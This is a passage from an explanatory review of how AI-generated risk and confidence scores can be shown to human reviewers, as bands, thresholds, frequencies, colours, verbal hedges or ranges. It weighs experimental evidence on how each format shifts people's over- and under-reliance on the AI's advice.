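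Suppose level 3 covers risks from 20% to 30% and level 4 covers risks from 30% to 40%. A judge who thinks of the levels as 25% and 35% would see a ten-point difference between defendants whose risks are 29% and 31%, but no difference between defendants whose risks are 21% and 29%.

A sharp change in decisions at a boundary can be appropriate. The threshold at 50 in the loan experiment worked because decisions were supposed to change there. A judge's decision has no single cutoff, since it also depends on the charge, the defendant's circumstances and the available conditions of release. Each of the five boundaries between levels could therefore sway a judge's decision even though nothing important changes there.

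Researchers can look for such jumps by comparing decisions just below and just above the edge of a band. If judges release far fewer people at level 4 than at level 3, even when the underlying risks are almost the same, the level itself is probably influencing them. The comparison is harder for a tool with only nine factors, because a single factor, such as an earlier missed court date, may move a defendant across the edge. The judge can see that factor in the file and may be responding to it instead of the level.

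A score's uncertainty also matters more near the edge of a band. In the earlier example of 400 matching loan cases, a score of 73% had a standard error of 2.2 points. If a band ends at 75%, the applicant has a roughly 18% chance of belonging in the next one. The officer can tell from the exact score that the applicant is close to the edge, but not from the band. Some systems have a middle category for doubtful cases. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from American lenders, have systems that sort applications into groups such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible".

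Lyu, Suen and Zhang (2023), in *Coarse Information Design*, worked out where to set the edges of the bands when a designer can send only a limited number of messages and more information is always useful. Each message should equal the average score in its band. Each edge should be a weighted average of the scores between the two neighbouring messages, with more weight where finer information is more valuable.

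If finer information is worth the same everywhere, the edge is halfway between the two messages. Suppose that a bank wants two bands and that high scores are more common than low ones, with the number of applicants rising in proportion to the score. If t is the edge, the average score is 2t/3 below it and (2/3)(1 − t³)/(1 − t²) above it. Setting t halfway between these averages gives

t² + t − 1 = 0

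so the edge is at about 62%, and the two messages are 41% and 82%. Two bands of equal width would put the edge at 50%.

But a band edge that summarises the scores well can be bad for a particular decision. If the bank approves everyone above 50%, an edge at 62% puts an applicant who scored 55% in the lower band, and an officer shown "41%" for that band will refuse. When someone with no other evidence makes a yes-or-no decision, they only need to know which side of the cutoff the score falls on, so the edge should be at the cutoff. Dreyfuss and Hoong recommend this threshold.

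The right cutoff depends on what each outcome costs:

cutoff = loss from a default / (loss from a default + gain from a repaid loan)

The loan experiment paid the same for both kinds of correct decision, which gives a cutoff of 50%. If a default costs a bank €8,000 and a repaid loan earns €2,000, the cutoff is 80%. If the bank raises its interest rate so that a repaid loan earns €4,000, the cutoff falls to 67%, assuming that applicants are no more likely to default at the higher rate. An officer who sees exact scores can apply the new cutoff immediately, but one who sees only "above 80%" or "below 80%" can't identify the applicants between 67% and 80% until someone changes the software.

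A bank could also set a different threshold for each officer. Using a statistical model of past decisions, Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that this would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. About 55% of specialists would keep the threshold at 50, while 30% would do better with 70 and 15% with 30. They had not yet tested this prediction on new decisions. An applicant with a score of 60 would also appear as "above 50" to one officer and "below 70" to another, which the bank might find hard to explain if the applicant complained.

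## Words, frequencies, colours and ranges instead of a bare number

Bands and thresholds give the officer less information than the exact score. A bank can also present 73% as a count of similar applicants, a coloured light or a phrase, or put a range beside the number. Colours and phrases remove detail too, so when they change what reviewers do, the reason may be either the new form or the missing detail.

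| Display | What the officer sees for a 73% risk | What it loses or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | "Of 100 applicants like this one, 73 default" | Adds a comparison group |
| Traffic light | A red light | Loses everything but the colour band, adds a hint about what to do |
| Words | "Rather likely to default" | Loses the exact figure, and readers may disagree on the meaning |
| Range | "73%, probably between 69% and 77%" | Adds how far off the score may be |

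### Frequencies

Many people, including doctors, misread probabilities, so researchers often recommend stating them as counts. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested whether counts also help people decide when to follow an AI. Fifty people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer judged whether each of 15 skin images showed cancer or a harmless mole. They gave an answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The AI classified 12 of the 15 correctly.

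The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. One showed no confidence score, another showed the model's raw confidence, for example 82, and a third showed the same score after calibration, for example 72. The fourth, the frequency display, gave the calibrated score as a count, for example that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar images harmless and that 51 of those 72 would actually be harmless.

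| Display | Wrong advice followed after a disagreement | Did people switch more often when the AI was more confident? |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence score | 8 of 18 (44%) | No |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) | No |
| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) | No |
| Calibrated frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) | Yes |

Only the frequency display made people respond to the AI's confidence, and it did so strongly (p < 0.001), but it did not reduce over-reliance. The differences in the middle column could easily be due to chance, and the groups were too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. If we treat each decision as independent, the 95% interval for frequencies compared with no score runs from about 19 points less over-reliance to 44 points more.

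The published totals also show that participants were about as likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. They disagreed with the AI in 375 cases and switched to its answer in 200. The AI was wrong in 86 of these disagreements, and participants switched in 46 of them (53%). It was right in the other 289, and participants switched in 154 (also 53%), so they rejected 47% of the correct advice. These totals combine all four displays, so they can't show whether frequencies reduced under-reliance.

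People followed the AI's confidence more closely without making fewer mistakes, probably because confidence was a poor guide on these images. The AI's raw confidence in its three wrong answers was 94%, 82% and 64%. The 94% was for a cancer that it called harmless, although 86% of participants had recognised the cancer on their own. Presenting a score as a frequency doesn't correct errors in the score, so a display that makes people respond more strongly to confidence will tend to make that mistake more common.

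Frequencies did help in one respect. When a participant and the AI gave the same wrong answer, the participant's confidence fell by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale with the frequency, but rose by 10 points with the raw percentage and by 13 points with no score. These cases don't count as over-reliance, but they matter in practice because a reviewer who feels less sure may ask for a second opinion.

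The wording of the frequency display makes the result harder to interpret. If "similar images" means images with the same score, the AI would call all 100 of them harmless, not 72. Readers also have to divide 51 by 72 to find the chance the answer is right. Someone who took the message to mean "51 out of 100" would think the AI much less reliable than it was, which could explain why people's confidence didn't rise. A simpler sentence, such as "of 100 answers with this score, 72 are right", might work differently. Cao and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment where frequencies helped people match their trust to the AI's confidence but did not make their decisions more accurate.

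Counts can help a bank avoid false precision because decimals look absurd in them. Nobody would write that 73.28 out of 100 applicants default. However, the bank could still write "7,328 out of 10,000", which might look even more impressive than 73.28%. Counts also require a calibrated model, since otherwise "73 out of 100 default" is false.

### Colours

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared numbers with traffic lights in an office task. The 104 participants, about half of them students, acted as customer service staff at a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten emails, they chose one of eight prepared replies, which an AI had ranked by how well they fitted the email. Half of the participants saw a decimal such as 0.57 beside each reply, and the rest saw a green, yellow or red light. A score of 0.57 is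 as precise as 57%, so the numbers were not unusually precise.

The AI's first choice was right for eight emails. For the other two, the correct reply was in second place.

| Email | AI's scores for its first and second choices | Colours | Correct with numbers | Correct with colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI | 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| IX | 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

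Colours led to more mistakes with email VI and fewer with email IX. Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light made the correct reply to email VI look worse than it was, while the two yellow lights made both replies to email IX look plausible. With numbers, one reply always has the higher score, which may encourage people to pick it. Both explanations fit what happens at the edges of bands.

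On the two emails where the AI was wrong, participants gave the correct reply 81% of the time with numbers and 86% with colours. On the eight where it was right, they did so 95% of the time with numbers and 92% with colours. Colours may therefore have reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, but both differences are small and depend on a few emails. Participants gave no answer before seeing the AI's ranking, so some who agreed with it would have chosen the same reply anyway.

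The differences for single emails are also less certain than they look. The researchers compared the groups on nine emails (everyone answered the tenth correctly). The smallest p value was 0.007, and a strict correction for nine tests would require one below about 0.006. All participants saw the same emails in the same order, so the wording of an email may have mattered as much as the display. Colours didn't make the work feel easier. Participants who saw them rated their workload at 32 out of 100, compared with 27 for those who saw numbers, a difference that could be due to chance.

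A lender that uses colours also has to decide what they stand for. Red beside a 73% risk of default means the applicant may not repay, while red beside a low confidence score means the model's answer may be wrong. A reviewer who works with both kinds of score could easily confuse the two meanings.

### Phrases that admit doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, studied how people respond when a language model's answer includes a warning that it may be wrong. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were correct for four of the questions. In two of the groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did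 not indicate that an answer was wrong. Participants could look up anything they liked.

People who saw first-person hedges answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 64% for people who saw the same answers without hedges. General hedges raised accuracy to 68%, but the improvement was not significant. People without AI did best, at 74%, mainly because the AI was often wrong.

An exploratory analysis separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers.

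| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group: plain answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group: hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| General group: plain answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| General group: hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge therefore prevented some over-reliance, raising accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. It also caused some under-reliance, lowering accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the AI's accuracy and it hedges at random, hedging helps only when

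(1 − p) × 8.4 > p × 3.0

so p must be below about 74%. For general hedges, with a gain of 15.2 points and a loss of 11.7, the limit is about 57%. These limits are rough, since they assume that people would react to a more accurate AI in the same way. A system that hedged mainly when it was wrong could benefit its users at much higher levels of accuracy. If it hedges indiscriminately, the benefit disappears as the model improves.

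The first-person group also did better on unhedged wrong answers (43.6%, against 33.0% for people whose AI never hedged). Seeing an AI express doubt a few times may make people check all of its answers more carefully. That would explain why accuracy differed by nine points between the groups but by only about two points between hedged and unhedged answers within the first-person group. However, the general group showed no such improvement on unhedged answers, so the pattern could be due to chance. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future, which could be a drawback where people already rely too little on a good system.

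Kim and colleagues compared hedged answers with answers that expressed no uncertainty. Their experiment is good evidence that a warning in words can reduce over-reliance, but it can't show that "I'm not sure" works better than "55% confident".

### Phrases that stand for a probability

A display can also replace the number with a phrase of roughly the same meaning. This removes false precision, but readers may understand the phrase differently. Official lists of such phrases don't fully solve this problem. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tested lists based on evidence about what people take each phrase to mean. Readers understood these better than the lists then used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and by American and British intelligence bodies. A bank that wants to use phrases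 should therefore find out how its own officers understand them.

Phrases can also change how people combine forecasts. In Strueder and Windschitl's *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* (2024), 241 people estimated a tennis team's chances after hearing from one scout and again after hearing from a second. In the main trials of the first study, both scouts gave the same forecast, such as "rather likely" or "70% probability". The second forecast moved participants' estimates further towards certainty when the scouts used phrases (0.45 points on a nine-point scale) than when they used numbers (0.15 points).

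Moving towards certainty is sometimes right. Suppose half of all applicants default, and two models each put an applicant's risk at 70%. If the models use entirely separate evidence, each forecast multiplies the odds of default by 7/3, and the combined odds are

7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9 ≈ 5.4

which is a risk of about 84%. If both models use the same records in the same way, the second forecast adds nothing and the risk is still 70%.

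Participants partly understood this, as they moved further when the scouts had watched different players than when both had watched the whole team. Strueder and Windschitl had expected phrases to make people more sensitive to this difference but found no sign that they did. Phrases led to larger movements in both situations. In a second study, with 238 people and scouts who disagreed slightly, the average movement was again larger with phrases (0.39 points) than with numbers (0.19), but the share of people who moved towards certainty didn't differ reliably.

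The forecasts came from human scouts and were about imaginary matches, but the result may also apply to banks, since many buy scores from more than one supplier. If two suppliers' models learned from the same credit records, an officer who reads "rather likely to default" twice may become too certain. Two percentages would probably reduce this risk. The experiments didn't measure whether participants' estimates were correct, so they can't show how much over-reliance or under-reliance either format causes.

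### Whether numbers create an illusion of rigour

Intelligence agencies have long preferred words to percentages because they worry that percentages look too scientific. A 2007 American intelligence estimate said that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". In 2015, a Defense Intelligence Agency memorandum told analysts that the agency did not condone using percentages to say how likely something is.

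Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this fear on 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. They turned it into three predictions. If numbers seem more reliable than words, decision-makers who see numbers should

- be more willing to support a proposed action, because the evidence for it seems solid
- react more strongly to good and bad odds alike, for example to a high chance that a hostage rescue will succeed or that a drone strike will harm civilians
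- be less willing to wait for more information.

The second prediction is closest to the idea that people give more weight to a more precise score. The other two concern haste, which could also affect a reviewer with a long queue.

Contrary to this fear, people who saw numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information than people who saw words. This may be because a number also shows the chance of failure. Strueder and Windschitl cite research suggesting that "likely" draws attention to the event happening, whereas a reader who sees "70%" can easily work out that there is a 30% chance it won't.

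This is the best evidence here from professionals, and it makes a general ban on numbers hard to defend. It is much less informative about decimals. Changing "likely" to 70% gives the reader new information, but changing 73% to 73.28% adds almost none. Decision-makers could respond sensibly to the first change and still take the second as a sign of better evidence. Greater caution also doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, because someone who supports fewer risky actions may reject good proposals as well as bad ones.

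Using numbers did make participants more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, especially if they were poor at the task. This matters for banks that ask officers to record their own estimate before they see the score. An officer who types in "40%" may feel surer of it than one who writes "fairly unlikely", and may then give a good score too little weight. The experiments didn't involve advice from an AI, so this remains a guess. Training could help. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

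Regulators of AI have been less specific than the intelligence agencies. Kim and colleagues, writing when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, describe its Article 14 as requiring developers to create and evaluate ways of preventing over-reliance. That requirement doesn't specify whether a score should appear as a number, a phrase or a colour, or how many digits it should have. Of the guidance discussed here, only Microsoft's advice to match a number's precision to the system's performance deals with digits. Kim and colleagues warn regulators against blanket rules on how systems express uncertainty until there is more research, and advise developers to test their wording on users first.

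### Ranges

A range is the most direct remedy for false precision because it shows how far off the score may be, which the officer needs to know to decide how much weight to give it. Suppose an officer whose own estimates are typically off by 10 points starts at 40% and sees a score of 73%. The best weight for the score is r² / (r² + s²), where r is the officer's typical error and s is the model's, so two models that both give 73% should get very different weights if their typical errors are very different.

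| Typical error of the score | Range on the screen | Best weight | Best final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 points | 69% to 77% | 0.95 | about 71% |
| 10 points | 53% to 93% | 0.50 | about 57% |

A bare 73% looks the same whether the score is reliable or uncertain, as does 73.28%. A range could therefore reduce both over-reliance on uncertain scores and under-reliance on reliable ones, which a fixed number of decimals cannot do.

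A range helps only if it includes the errors that matter. The intervals for Pate and colleagues' first model, for example, covered sampling error but not the much larger differences between models. Such an interval can make a score look more trustworthy than it is. Ranges can also have too many decimals. Writing "68.65% to 77.35%" suggests the bank knows the size of its own uncertainty to a hundredth of a point.

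Readers may also misunderstand what a range refers to. For a house price, it covers the prices the house could sell for. An applicant either defaults or doesn't, so "69% to 77%" can only describe the default rate among similar applicants. An officer might instead take it to mean that the applicant is unusually predictable.

The case for ranges in AI review rests largely on this reasoning and on evidence from similar displays. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes that, in earlier work, people made better decisions when they saw an estimate with an interval than when they saw the estimate alone. In the paper's own analysis of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer.

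Kim and colleagues describe a more closely related experiment, in which people valued houses with help from an AI. The screen showed the AI's uncertainty as a quantile dot plot, which divides the range of possible values into equally likely parts and draws a dot for each. The plots made participants slow down and think more analytically. Kim and colleagues also note that even experts often misinterpret numbers and graphics that express uncertainty. A bank would therefore have to teach its officers how to read a range.

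Explaining where the uncertainty comes from may not add much. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict and no explanation. The three groups were about equally confident in their decisions (5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7) and reported similar reliance on the AI. Participants did feel more confident when the AI's certainty was high, so they had noticed how certain it was. But people's behaviour can differ even when their self-reports don't, as in the photo experiment by Li and colleagues.

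### Less reliance is not always better reliance

Any of these displays could make reviewers more cautious about every score, good or bad. If researchers count only how often people follow wrong advice, this added caution will look like a success. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) avoided this mistake by measuring responses to good and bad advice separately. Its 400 participants answered law school admission questions and estimated how many beans were in a jar. They answered alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then answered again.

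One group saw the model's advice unchanged. A second also saw a disclaimer asking them to verify the information. A third saw the advice with words highlighted in red or pink if the model had given them a low probability. A fourth saw an argument or calculation without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. None of the displays included a confidence score. The highlighting showed uncertainty with colour, but the model can give a correct word a low probability.

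The table covers only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice. For the beans, any movement towards the advice counts as following it.

| Display | Law questions: followed good advice | Law questions: followed bad advice | Beans: followed good advice | Beans: followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
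| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the law questions, highlighting cut over-reliance by 18 points, a statistically significant change. It also seems to have cut the use of good advice by 14 points, but that change was not significant. On the bean estimates, leaving out the answer cut the use of bad advice by 28 points and of good advice by 24, and both changes were significant. People relied on the AI less without becoming much better at choosing when to rely on it.

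Bo and colleagues measured that ability by dividing the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. A ratio of 1 means people follow both equally often. On the law questions, the ratio was 1.17 with plain advice and 1.62 with the disclaimer, which was the only significant improvement (p = 0.04). The researchers made dozens of comparisons without correcting for their number, and the disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio for the beans, so this result may be due to chance. They also expect people to stop noticing a warning that appears every time.

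The ratio can rise even when decisions get worse. Highlighting raised it from 1.17 to 1.35 on the law questions. Good and bad advice were equally common in the experiment. Suppose instead that the advice is good in 80% of disagreements and people behave the same way.

| Display | Right choices between own answer and advice |
|---|---|
| Plain advice | 0.8 × 66% + 0.2 × 44% ≈ 62% |
| Disclaimer | 0.8 × 71% + 0.2 × 56% = 68% |
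| Highlighting | 0.8 × 52% + 0.2 × 62% = 54% |
| Answer left out | 0.8 × 58% + 0.2 × 63% = 59% |

With an AI this good, highlighting would cause more mistakes, by leading people to reject good advice, than it would prevent. Real participants might notice that the advice was better and follow it more, so the exact figures are uncertain.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways to support decisions and found that showing the AI's confidence led people to agree with it more when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. A plain score may therefore already do some of what the alternatives are meant to do, so a bank that wants to replace it should test the new display against the score rather than against a screen that shows no uncertainty.
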